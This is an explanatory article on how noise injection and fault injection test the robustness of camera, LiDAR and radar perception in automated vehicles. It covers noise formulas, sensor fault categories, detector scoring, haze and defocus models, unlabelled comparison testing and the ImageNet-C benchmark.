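# Noise injection and fault injection as robustness tests for machine perception in safety-critical systems

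## Noise, faults and failures in machine perception

Machine perception is the part of an automated system that turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, for example, that a pedestrian is crossing from the right twenty metres ahead. In a modern vehicle, its central component is usually a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from example images instead of following rules written by an engineer. Engineers cannot tell by inspecting such a program how it will handle an image slightly worse than those it trained on, so they test it. In noise injection, they deliberately degrade the input, for instance by adding random speckle, blur or artificial fog to recorded images. In fault injection, they introduce a fault into a sensor, chip, program or data link and observe whether the rest of the system detects it, tolerates it or fails as a result. The two methods overlap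 because a faulty sensor often produces noisy images.

### From light to brakes

When a car travels at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian standing in the road, several things can degrade its camera's image. Fog can scatter light from the pedestrian before it reaches the lens, and glare from a low sun can obscure it. A crack in the lens also scatters light, and raindrops or condensation smear the image. Behind the lens, a Bayer filter passes red, green or blue light to each pixel of the image sensor, which converts the light into numbers. Single pixels can die, and some defects produce parallel lines across the whole image.

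An image signal processor then rebuilds a full-colour picture from the mosaic, corrects colour fringes and suppresses noise. When one of these routines fails, the picture comes out pixelated or in the wrong colours. The frame then travels over a data link, which can lose it, truncate it or deliver it late. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogues such faults for cameras, radar and LiDAR (a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses and outputs a cloud of points).

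The neural network turns the frame into a list of boxes, each with a class ("pedestrian") and a confidence between 0 and 1. It can fail even when every part before it has worked. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) note in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* that a network can give a wrong answer with 100% confidence. Planning software uses the list to predict where the pedestrian will be and decides to brake, and control software sends the command to the brakes. Many designs add a supervision module that checks that all the other modules are working and can stop the car if, for example, a sensor drops out. This module can act only on problems it detects, and it may miss a smeared pedestrian because the frame is still a valid array of numbers.

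### Fault, error and failure

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, as defined in ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a component or system to fail. An error is a difference between a computed or measured value and the correct one. A failure occurs when a fault takes effect and ends an intended behaviour.

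If a defect in the camera's firmware delivers every frame 0.8 seconds late, the defect is the fault. At 50 km/h the car covers about 11 metres in that time, so when the software computes a distance of 15 metres to the pedestrian, the true distance is about 4 metres. This discrepancy is the error. If the car is programmed to brake hard at 15 metres, it starts braking at about 4 metres, far too late to stop. The failure is that the car doesn't stop in time.

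A fault does not always lead to a failure. A dead pixel that always reads black causes no error while that part of the scene is black. An error in the camera's distance estimate causes no failure if a radar measurement overrides it in time. Designers add fault tolerance to break the chain from fault to error to failure, and fault injection is a way to count how often the chain breaks.

Perception researchers use "fault" more loosely than the standard does. Possenti and colleagues, for example, apply it to fog, which is not a camera defect. Researchers commonly call a change to the data itself a corruption, meaning a defined alteration, such as noise, blur, fog or lost points, that leaves the scene recognisable to a person. Ferreira and colleagues similarly separate noise from what they call anomalies, such as an entirely black frame, which carries no information about the scene and which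 a classifier could label correctly only by chance. Benchmarks grade corruptions by severity, usually from 1 to 5.

### Three noise formulas

An ordinary digital image stores each pixel's brightness as a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Let *x* = 100, a darkish grey, be the clean value of one pixel, and let *y* be its value after the noise. Software rounds *y* to a whole number and limits it to the range 0 to 255.

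Gaussian noise imitates the random fluctuations of the sensor's electronics. It adds to each pixel an independent random number from a bell curve:

*y* = *x* + *σz*, where *z* follows the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Gaussian noise adds *σz* to a pixel's value, where *σ* is the strength of the noise and *z* is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. If *z* = 1.2, a pixel value of 100 rises to 112 at *σ* = 10 and to 148 at *σ* = 40. Over many draws, about two thirds of the results fall between 90 and 110 at *σ* = 10 and between 60 and 140 at *σ* = 40.

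Shot noise has its cause in the light. Photons arrive one by one at random moments, so a pixel that should collect 20 of them in an exposure may collect 16 or 24. The Poisson distribution describes such counts:

*k* ~ Poisson(*cx*/255), *y* = 255*k*/*c*,

where *k* is the number of photons counted and *c* is the average count for a pure white pixel. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so the relative noise grows as the light fades. In good light, with *c* = 2,550, the pixel expects 1,000 photons, give or take 32; a count of 1,032 gives *y* = 103. In poor light, with *c* = 51, it expects 20, give or take 4.5, and a count of 24 gives *y* = 120. This is the grain familiar from photographs taken at night.

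Salt-and-pepper noise resembles dead pixels, saturated pixels and transmission errors. It replaces values outright:

*y* = 0 with probability *p*/2, *y* = 255 with probability *p*/2, and *y* = *x* otherwise.

At *p* = 0.02, the pixel keeps its value of 100 in 98% of cases, turns black in 1% and turns white in 1%. At *p* = 0.2, it keeps its value in 80% of cases, turns black in 10% and turns white in 10%. In a five-megapixel frame, these noise levels corrupt about 100,000 and one million pixels, respectively.

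All three formulas treat each pixel independently, but much real degradation does not affect pixels independently. Fog dims distant objects more than near ones, a crack in a lens stays in the same place from frame to frame, and a frame can arrive late without any noisy pixels. A test that used only these formulas would miss most of what can happen to a camera.

### Five origins of sensor faults

Possenti and colleagues sort faults by root cause rather than symptom. The table lists their five categories, with a camera example and the number of routines their open-source fault-injection toolkit provides for each. They call the last category "synergistic".

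| Origin | Example in a camera | Camera routines | LiDAR routines | Radar routines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Dead pixels, broken lens | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Environmental | Fog, glare, dirt on the window | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Calibration | Uncorrected lens distortion | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Software | Lower half of the frame missing | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Combined | Cracked lens with condensation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
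| Total | | 41 | 27 | 26 |

The cause of bad sensor data affects whether a second sensor will help. When the sun blinds a camera, the radar still measures distances, and software that fuses the two can rely on the radar. A camera that vibration has knocked out of alignment is harder to detect because its images look normal, and only a comparison with another sensor reveals the offset. Frozen or late frames corrupt the data before it reaches the fusion software. Combined faults can resemble ordinary clutter in the scene, and a detector built for single faults may miss them.

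The cause also determines which safety standard applies. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A dead pixel is a malfunction because the part no longer does what it was designed to do. In fog, the camera works as designed, but the design is not good enough for the conditions. ISO 21448, the standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such hazards and treats fog as a triggering condition that exposes a performance limit. The division is not always clear. A cracked lens that lets moisture in falls partly under each standard, and Possenti and colleagues concede that a miscalibration due to ageing could go under either.

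The toolkit takes a recorded drive from the user and alters a run of consecutive frames at one of four strengths: mild, moderate, severe or extreme. A crack keeps the same shape throughout the run, while transient noise changes with every frame. The toolkit logs the fault, affected part, severity and random seed for each frame, so that another laboratory can regenerate the corrupted frame from the clean one.

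Some routines follow a physical law. For fog and other scatter in the air, the LiDAR routine multiplies the strength of each laser return by exp(−2*βr*), where *r* is the distance to the object and *β* measures how strongly the air absorbs and scatters light. The factor of 2 accounts for the pulse travelling out and back. The routine relates *β* to the visibility *V* by *V* = 3.912/*β*. An object 50 metres away therefore returns 14% of its clear-air intensity at a visibility of 200 metres and 2% at 100 metres. Other routines don't follow a physical law, and their designers chose larger parameters for the higher levels.

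The paper acknowledges that the routines imitate the symptoms of a failing sensor and do not simulate its physics. Nobody has yet calibrated the severity levels against real damaged sensors, so "severe" does not correspond to a known amount of wear or rain. The published examples show one frame per type of sensor, and benchmarking actual detectors is left to future work. The toolkit applies at most one fault to each frame, so it tests simultaneous faults only through its nine ready-made combinations. Its designers advise users to read results as evidence of sensitivity, not as safety figures. A detector whose performance collapses at "moderate" has a weakness worth investigating, but the result does not indicate how often cars will crash.

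### The parts of a fault-injection experiment

Fault injection is much older than its use on neural networks. Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, set out a procedure for testing fault-tolerant computers by physically disturbing a working prototype. Their tool, MESSALINE, injected faults at the pins of the prototype's chips, and they tried it on part of a computerised railway interlocking and on a distributed communication system. A dependable system can run for years between failures, as Benso and Di Carlo (2011) observe in *The Art of Fault Injection*, so experimenters have to cause faults to study its reaction without a long wait.

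Benso and Di Carlo divide an experiment into four parts, under a scheme named FARM that they credit to a 1993 paper by Arlat's group:

- **Faults.** The fault model specifies what the experimenter injects, where and when; for a sensor it also has to fix how long and how strongly.
- **Activation.** The system needs a workload during the test, such as a recorded drive or a simulated route.
- **Readouts.** The experimenter records raw behaviour, for instance detections, alarms and brake commands.
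- **Measures.** From the readouts come the summary figures, such as the share of faults that the system detected.

The number of possible experiments grows quickly. Forty-one camera faults at four strengths, each starting at any of the 6,000 frames in a ten-minute recording, make 984,000 experiments, even with a fixed duration. Experimenters therefore run only a sample, and Benso and Di Carlo warn that uniform sampling gives every fault the same weight in the result, even if the affected part is rarely used. The same mistake with a camera would be to average results for fog and a shattered lens as if drivers met both equally often. Benso and Di Carlo add that researchers often choose a fault, such as the flip of a single memory bit, because their tool can inject it easily. Perception researchers may choose Gaussian noise for the same reason, since adding it takes one line of code.

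The field has not fully settled whether injected faults behave like real ones. *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques* (Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues, 2003) addresses the question indirectly, by comparing injection techniques with one another. The experiments disturbed the same computer with heavy-ion radiation, interference at the chip pins, electromagnetic interference and changes to its machine code, while a third computer compared its messages with those of an undisturbed "golden" twin. Techniques that cause different errors complement each other, but when they cause similar errors an engineer can use whichever is most convenient. Even when two techniques agree, showing that either one resembles a fault in service requires records of real faults, which are hard to collect.

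### Component tests and closed-loop tests

A component test scores the perception module alone, on recorded data. Ferreira and colleagues adapted the FARM scheme to this kind of test. Their workload was a stream of images, and their faults were five kinds of unfamiliar input, including noise, anomalies and classes absent from the network's training data. They tested image classifiers together with three safety monitors, add-on programs meant to reject the classifier's answer when the input looks unreliable. For each image they recorded the true label, the classifier's answer and whether the monitor raised an alarm. Across 79 datasets, the monitors were no more accurate than one that raised alarms at random. Newer monitors may do better, but the result shows why a designer has to test the monitor as well as the classifier.

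In a closed-loop test, the system's output moves the vehicle, in simulation or on a track, and so changes the system's next input. With recorded data, missing a pedestrian in one frame does not affect the next. In a closed loop, the miss may delay braking and bring the vehicle closer to the pedestrian, or it may have no consequence if the system detects the pedestrian in the next frame, a tenth of a second later.

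In *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation*, Matos, Durães and Cunha (2025) tested the driving software Autoware in the simulator CARLA by silencing sensors or adding severe noise to their data on its way from the simulator to the software. Faults in the LiDAR and in the gyroscope, which measures rotation, often led to erratic motion and collisions, whereas Autoware tolerated faults in satellite positioning and in the accelerometers well. Scores for individual components would not have shown this difference in how the faults affect driving.

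*FaultGene* (2026), which ran driving software on real hardware in a simulated world, found that bit flips in the perception program generally reduced mission success less than bit flips in planning. Bit flips in the control program did the most harm because they act directly on the steering and brakes. Perception faults can still be serious. A flipped bit in a perception program is a different fault from a LiDAR that has stopped sending data, and the collisions in the CARLA experiment began with problems in the sensor data.

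### How to score a detector

Showing that noise made a detector worse requires a score. A detector outputs many candidate boxes, most with low confidence, and the system acts only on those whose confidence is above a chosen detection threshold. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a real object sufficiently. A common rule requires the area shared by the predicted box and the object's labelled box to be at least half of the total area they cover.

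A detector tested on 100 images containing 200 pedestrians might report 180 boxes at a threshold of 0.5, of which 160 are correct. It has missed 40 pedestrians, so its miss rate is 20%, and the 20 wrong boxes make 0.2 false positives per image. If the threshold is raised to 0.8, perhaps 124 boxes remain, 120 of them correct. The miss rate then doubles to 40%, and false positives fall to 0.04 per image. A miss rate therefore means little without the threshold or the false-positive rate that goes with it. Both kinds of mistake matter for a car, since a false positive can make it brake hard unnecessarily.

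Average precision summarizes the trade-off across all thresholds in one number. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct (160 of 180, or 89%, at the lower threshold), and recall is the share of real objects found (80%). Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and a perfect detector scores 1, or 100%. Papers that cover several classes of object average this figure over the classes and call the result mean average precision.

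Average precision depends only on the order of the confidences, not on their size, so a robustness test that relies on it can miss important failures. If haze lowered every confidence by 0.2, average precision would not change, but a car with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would no longer detect any pedestrian who had scored between 0.5 and 0.7.

### Gradual and abrupt loss

Some loss of performance in bad conditions is unavoidable, because the image no longer contains the necessary information. Engineers can hope to influence how performance falls as conditions worsen. The table gives the recall, in per cent, of two hypothetical detectors as a corruption becomes more severe.

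| Severity level | 0 (clean) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 92 | 84 | 74 | 62 | 50 | 40 |
| Detector B | 92 | 91 | 90 | 88 | 26 | 15 |

As severity increases, detector A's performance declines gradually, while detector B's stays nearly level until it drops by 62 points between levels 3 and 4. Both average exactly 62% over levels 1 to 5, so a benchmark that published only the mean would rank them equal. B is better in light haze, but its performance there would give a car relying on it almost no warning of the drop. Engineers call such a large loss after a small change in the input brittleness.

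Graceful degradation requires a curve like detector A's, but the system must also report the loss and act more cautiously, for example by slowing down, which no curve can show. Detector A alone therefore does not qualify. It misses half of all pedestrians at level 4, and a car that kept driving at full speed with it could be more dangerous than one with detector B and a reliable alarm at level 3.

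## Person detectors under mild blur and haze

In *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (2018), Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) tested several of the leading person detectors of the time on computer-degraded images. They showed that a detector can stop detecting a person after a change to the image that a human viewer would barely notice. Researchers already knew that an attacker could compute a tiny change that stops a network from recognising a bus, but blur and haze occur without an attacker and will eventually affect any outdoor camera.

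One of the detectors was MS-CNN, a convolutional neural network that scans the image with small learned filters and detects objects at several sizes. The team applied two kinds of change to the images. Simple changes follow the same rule everywhere in the image. Gaussian blur, for example, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, and the weights follow a bell curve whose width in pixels sets the strength of the blur. The changes the team called contextual, haze and defocus, also depend on the distance from the camera to each point in the scene. These distances come from stereo images, taken by two cameras side by side.

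*Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017) presented the laboratory's earlier dataset, which contains labelled stereo video of people in orange and apple orchards, filmed from a tractor and a pickup truck. A benchmark drawn from part of it has about 76,000 labelled images. Orchards are hard for a person detector because workers crouch and reach, and leaves often hide part of the body.

### Haze that thickens with distance

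Haze affects a camera in two ways. It scatters some of the object's light away from the lens, and it scatters daylight into the lens. The usual model combines the two:

*I* = *Jt* + *A*(1 − *t*), where *t* = exp(−*βd*).

Here *J* is the brightness of a pixel in clear air, *I* its brightness in haze and *A* the brightness of the haze. The transmission *t* is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, which falls exponentially with the distance *d*. The coefficient *β* is the one in Possenti and colleagues' LiDAR formula, but the factor of 2 drops out because the light travels only one way, from the object to the camera.

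At a visibility of 200 metres, *β* is 3.912/200, or about 0.0196 per metre. Suppose a pixel on a worker's dark jacket has a brightness of 60 in clear air and the haze has a brightness of 220. If the worker stands 50 metres away, *t* = exp(−0.978) = 0.376, and the pixel's brightness becomes 60 × 0.376 + 220 × 0.624 = 160. At 10 metres, *t* is 0.822 and the brightness becomes 88.

The loss of contrast matters more than the change in brightness. If the foliage just behind the worker has a brightness of 90, the jacket differs from it by 30 in clear air. Haze multiplies this difference by *t*, which leaves 25 at 10 metres and 11 at 50 metres. A simpler simulation that applied *t* = 0.822 to the whole image would give the worker at 50 metres more than twice his real contrast.

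To find *d*, software matches points between the two stereo images. A nearby object shifts more between them than a distant one, and the distance is *d* = *fB*/*p*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the gap between the cameras and *p* is the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a gap of 10 centimetres, a shift of 20 pixels means 10 metres and a shift of 4 pixels means 50 metres. The method becomes imprecise at long distances. If the worker is 50 metres away, a matching error of one pixel would give a distance of 40 or 67 metres, and the simulated transmission would be 0.46 or 0.27.

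Depth improves simulated defocus for a similar reason. A lens focused at one distance spreads light from a point at any other distance into a small disc. For a simple thin lens, the diameter of this disc on the sensor is

*b* = *D* × *F*/(*s* − *F*) × |*d* − *s*|/*d*,

where *D* is the width of the lens opening, *F* the focal length and *s* the distance in focus. Take a lens with an 8-millimetre focal length and a 4-millimetre opening, wrongly focused at 2 metres, in front of a sensor with pixels 4 micrometres wide. Light from a point on a person 3 metres away spreads over about 1.3 pixels, and from a person 20 metres away over about 3.6 pixels. Gaussian blur of a fixed width would treat both people alike.

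### The false positives needed to keep one person

A benchmark score averaged over thousands of images can hide the loss of a single person. Pezzementi and colleagues therefore also asked how many false positives per image an operator would have to accept in order still to detect a particular person. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the detector on a large set of labelled images and count the false positives per image at every possible detection threshold.
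2. Take one image of a labelled person and note the confidence of the box around that person.
3. Set the threshold at exactly that confidence and look up the corresponding number of false positives per image. This is the lowest rate at which the detector still reports this person.
4. Degrade the image, note the new confidence and look up the rate again.

Suppose a detector finds a worker with a confidence of 0.95, and a threshold of 0.95 yields one false positive per thousand images. If haze lowers the confidence to 0.4, the original threshold would miss the worker. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would detect the worker again but yield one false positive per image, a thousand times the original rate.

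Pezzementi and colleagues published the images in which moderate blur and haze changed MS-CNN's results the most. In all of them, the required false-detection rate rose by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. At ten frames per second, a vehicle starting from 0.001 false detections per frame would go from one false person every 100 seconds to between ten and 1,000 per second. It could not brake for all of them, so in practice its engineers would leave the threshold where it was, and the vehicle would not detect the worker.

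The laboratory's own benchmark gives a sense of which thresholds are usable. It compares detectors at false-positive rates from 0.001 to 0.1, a hundredfold range, according to NREC's *Human Detection and Tracking* page. If the rate needed to detect a person started in that range, a thousandfold rise would push it out.

These images are the most extreme cases, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such losses occur. They do show that a moderate change is sometimes enough, and a vehicle that meets thousands of people will encounter some of these cases. The size of the rise also depends on whether the false-positive curve was measured on clean or hazy images. Haze may lower the confidence of wrong boxes too, in which case the hazy curve would give a smaller rise. An engineer who sets one threshold in clear weather and never adjusts it needs the clean curve.

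Barely perceptible changes could cause catastrophic drops in performance with both the simple and the depth-based methods. In some cases, the team could also predict a detector's robustness to the depth-based changes without any depth information, probably because all parts of one person are at nearly the same distance, so realistic haze looks almost uniform within that person's box. Anyone with recordings from only one camera can therefore use uniform changes to at least identify the weakest detectors. But because the prediction worked only in some cases, a detector that passes the simple test may still fail in haze that depends on distance.

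### Two runs over unlabelled footage

All of these measurements need images in which someone has marked every person, which takes a lot of work. *Unlocking AI Value with Unlabeled Data*, MfgRobots' reworked version of an *EE Times* article, quotes an estimate by Carol Reiley, co-founder of the self-driving company Drive.ai, that one hour of driving takes people about 800 hours to label. At that rate, 10,000 hours of footage would take eight million hours.

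Metamorphic testing avoids much of this cost. A tester who doesn't know the correct output for any single input can still check whether the outputs for two related inputs are consistent. For example, a program that calculates sines should return the same value for *x* and π − *x*, which a tester can check without knowing the correct value. Similarly, slightly blurring an image should not change which people a person detector finds. Engineers can also apply the method to LiDAR, for instance by adding a few stray points to the data that the driving software Apollo receives.

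Edge Case Research, a company co-founded by Philip Koopman, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, turned the idea into a product called Hologram. It runs footage through a perception system once as recorded and once with a slight change, and compares the two lists of detections. The simulation company Ansys, which built Hologram into its own software, says the change is typically a blur. According to MfgRobots, an orange bar in Hologram's display marks a near miss and a red bar marks a complete failure to detect the object. In one example, the system under test failed to detect a stop sign against a noisy background.

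The flagged scenes can suggest what causes the errors. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) showed examples in which the detector missed a person beside a light pole, missed another in front of a dark vehicle, and produced a false detection from a lane marking. An engineer who finds many flags next to poles can collect more images of people there.

A patent application from Edge Case Research, *Automated Identification of Training Data Candidates for Perception Systems* (2023), describes a workflow built around such comparisons. Software stores the differences between the runs in a database and can filter them, for example to keep only pedestrians more than 250 pixels tall. People then label the selected scenes, and the developers retrain the network on them and repeat the comparison. If retraining no longer brings a meaningful gain (the application gives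 0.5% as an example), the developers change the network's design. The application describes better perception as an expected result, not a measured one. Its reasoning is plausible, because training on a scene where slight blur makes the network miss a pedestrian probably helps more than training on a randomly chosen scene.

### Why agreement does not prove correctness

The comparison uses the clean run in place of a label, and the clean run can be wrong. Suppose a recording contains 1,000 pedestrians and a detector handles them as follows.

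| Pedestrians | Clean run | Blurred run | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | Detected | Detected | No |
| 40 | Detected | Missed | Yes |
| 10 | Missed | Detected | Yes |
| 50 | Missed | Missed | No |

The comparison flags 50 pedestrians and overlooks another 50, whom the detector missed both times. The two runs aren't enough to calculate the true miss rate on the clean footage, which is 6%, because neither shows that there were 1,000 pedestrians. A detector that never reported anything would pass the test, because its two runs would match and produce no flags.

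Ansys (2020) describes a detector that recognised pedestrians along a street but missed a construction worker in a neon yellow vest because its training images had not included such vests. If the detector makes the same mistake in the original and blurred runs, whether by missing the worker or by detecting a false pedestrian, comparing the runs does not reveal it. A flag can also mean that blurring corrected a mistake, as when a false pedestrian disappears. A person therefore has to review the flagged scenes, and a labelled sample is still needed to estimate how many objects the detector misses altogether. The 2023 patent application includes a separate procedure that compares unaltered footage with existing labels.

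Another way to find errors without labels is to compare different detectors on the same image. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, did this with five models at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For each image of a stop sign, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the five confidences, counting any confidence below 0.2 as zero. If four models gave 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.7 and the fifth gave 0.1, which counts as zero, the mean would be 0.65 and the standard deviation 0.33. The large spread would mark the image as difficult.

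When one model gets a sign wrong in every version of an image, the other models can still give different results, so the method can catch some of the errors that Hologram's comparison would miss. But all five models were trained on the same public image collection, COCO, and models with the same gaps in their training can make the same mistake. Fog and a low sun affected the models most in the experiments. These were run largely in the CARLA simulator, with a qualitative check on footage from a real test vehicle.

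### The same question for current detectors

MS-CNN is now outdated, so its results cannot show how a current detector would behave. In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) tested four detectors that are more widely used, using a method similar to the comparison of two runs. They took 100 images, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO, and added simulated weather in steps of 2.5% of the maximum strength. At each step they compared the output with that for the clean image. The point of failure was the first step at which the object's class changed or its box moved too far. The table gives the average point of failure on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher figures mean greater stability. The overall figure also includes four changes in lighting.

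| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow | All seven conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| YOLOv11s | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| YOLOv5s | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Detectron2 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

Faster R-CNN, a design from 2015, was the most stable. It first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them, whereas the faster YOLO detectors do both in one pass. YOLOv11s was hardly more stable than the older YOLOv5s and did worse in snow, so newer detectors don't always handle bad weather better. Training on synthetic bad weather helped, but with diminishing returns, and too much of it made the detectors less robust again.

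Pettersen and Zhu suggest that Faster R-CNN becomes dangerous to rely on at a fog level of 0.70. That is too high for a safety limit, because 0.70 is an average and many images failed at lower levels. The standard deviation was 0.18, so if the points of failure followed a bell curve, about one image in six would have failed below 0.52. Pettersen and Zhu themselves recommend taking the standard deviation into account. The fog scale is a software setting and does not give visibility in metres. In snow, the confidence of all four detectors fell sharply at the first step and then partly recovered, which Pettersen and Zhu attribute to the way the software draws snow.

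Like all unlabelled comparisons, the method also cannot show whether an output is correct, because it compares each output only with the clean output. Faster R-CNN scored exactly 1.00 for brightening on all 100 images, and the paper concludes that it still detected objects correctly at full strength. A detector that gave the same wrong output with and without brightening would receive the same score, so a perfect score should be checked against labels.

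*Robust Onion*, by contrast, uses labels. In it, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) tested six families of open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever object a user names. They measured robustness as the share of a detector's clean-image score that it kept on degraded images. On pixelated images, the mean average precision of one large model, GLEE-Pro, fell from 50.8 to 44.7, or 88% of its clean score. The smallest version of YOLO-World fell from 37.5 to 5.3, or 14%.

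Most of the difference came from the backbone, the part of the network that extracts visual features from the pixels. Detectors with similar backbones had similar robustness, even when the rest of their design and their training differed. Large transformer backbones generally did better than convolutional ones such as MS-CNN's. Scores typically began to drop at severity level 3, where the software shrinks each side of the image to an eighth of its length and enlarges it again. On average, these detectors tolerate mild pixelation well. But a good average does not rule out the loss of individual people that the 2018 team found, and neither of the two newer papers reports the false positives a detector must accept to keep detecting a particular person.

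Pathak and colleagues also found that detectors miss a larger share of small objects than of large ones when images are degraded. Distant pedestrians are therefore especially likely to be missed in haze, because they cover the fewest pixels and lose the most contrast. Using a standard formula for stopping distance, Vassilev and colleagues calculated that a car travelling at 48 km/h on wet asphalt needs about 51 metres to stop, including one second of reaction time. At that distance, a person 1.7 metres tall would be about 67 pixels high in the camera from the stereo example, and haze with a visibility of 200 metres would remove more than 60% of the contrast.

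## ImageNet-C: measuring image classifiers under graded noise

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a fixed set of degraded photographs for testing image classifiers. Classification is a simpler task than object detection, because a classifier gives one label to a whole image and doesn't have to locate anything. The photographs come from ImageNet, a public collection sorted into 1,000 classes, such as "fire truck" and "rose hip". Because the set is fixed, researchers can't pick the corruptions that their own network handles well. The benchmark made its five severity levels standard, and they are now common in tests of object detectors. Later benchmarks extended the scheme to 3D detection with cameras and LiDAR.

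### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

The benchmark applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The last column of the table gives the range of AlexNet's errors on them, each averaged over the five severity levels. AlexNet is the 2012 network that made deep learning popular for vision.

| Group | Corruptions | AlexNet's error |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | 89–92% |
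| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | 79–83% |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | 57–87% |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | 61–85% |

Impulse noise is the colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, and elastic distortion stretches or squeezes small regions of the image. For the fog, an algorithm generates a different random cloud pattern for each image. This fog does not thicken with distance, as the haze in the orchard experiments does, because ordinary photographs carry no depth information. Each of the 15 corruptions has five severity levels, which gives 75 degraded versions of every photograph, or 3.75 million images in all. The mildest versions are barely noticeable, and the strongest ruin the picture.

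Researchers may not train a network on ImageNet-C's corruptions and then report its score as robustness. The benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it has never seen, so training on them would produce a score that overstates its robustness to others. Researchers may still crop and mirror training images or add other distortions, such as uniform noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four separate corruptions for tuning methods: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter on the lens and altered colour saturation.

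### Two ways to score a network

The basic measurement is the top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring class is wrong. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so a plain average would mostly reflect the hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by AlexNet's errors on the same images. For one corruption, let *E*ₛ be the network's error at severity *s* and *A*ₛ AlexNet's. The corruption error is

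CE = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + *E*₄ + *E*₅) / (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₃ + *A*₄ + *A*₅).

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values, usually multiplied by 100. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

A relative version counts only the errors that the corruption adds. It subtracts the clean-image errors *E*₀ and *A*₀ at each of the five levels:

relative CE = (*E*₁ + … + *E*₅ − 5*E*₀) / (*A*₁ + … + *A*₅ − 5*A*₀).

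The average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE. In the following example, AlexNet's clean error is real and the other figures are invented.

| Error (%) at severity | 0 (clean) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 24 | 30 | 40 | 55 | 70 | 85 | 280 |
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 70 | 80 | 89 | 95 | 98 | 432 |

The corruption error is 280/432 = 0.65. The relative version is (280 − 120)/(432 − 217.5) = 160/214.5 = 0.75.

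The scores differ because the network's lead over AlexNet is smaller on corrupted images. It makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images (24/43.5) and 65% as many on corrupted ones. The relative score compares only the errors that corruption adds, and the ratio for those is 75%. That ratio must exceed 65% to raise the overall ratio from 55% to 65%. The relative score is higher than the ordinary one whenever a network's lead is larger on clean images than on corrupted ones.

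Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the relative score to identify networks that degrade gracefully, but it can penalize networks for being accurate on clean images, because AlexNet's clean error is already high and has less room to rise. Suppose a network has a clean error of 10%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, and both reach 98% at every severity level. The CE is 1.00 because their errors on the corrupted images are equal, but the relative CE is 88/54.5 = 1.61 because the network's error rose by 88 percentage points and AlexNet's by only 54.5. Both scores also average over the severity levels, so neither shows an abrupt drop in accuracy between two levels.

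### From AlexNet to ResNet

The table gives the original results for networks trained only on clean images.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, made far fewer errors than AlexNet on both clean and corrupted images, but its relative mCE was slightly above 100. Averaged over all corruptions, AlexNet's error rose 35 points, from 43.5% to about 79%, and ResNet-50's rose 37 points, from 23.9% to about 61%. Elastic distortion shows the effect most clearly, raising AlexNet's error by 21 points and ResNet-50's by 31, although ResNet-50 still made fewer errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that several years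 of progress in accuracy had barely changed robustness to corruption itself.

The later ResNeXt networks did better on both scores, and the larger one did best. Preprocessing images with an algorithm that evens out local contrast reduced ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 74.5, but a standard noise filter raised it to 82.1. The filter probably removed fine detail from images with other corruptions, and this outweighed the gain on noisy ones. A camera's image signal processor also suppresses noise, so an engineer who strengthens that step for night driving should check how it affects images taken in fog.

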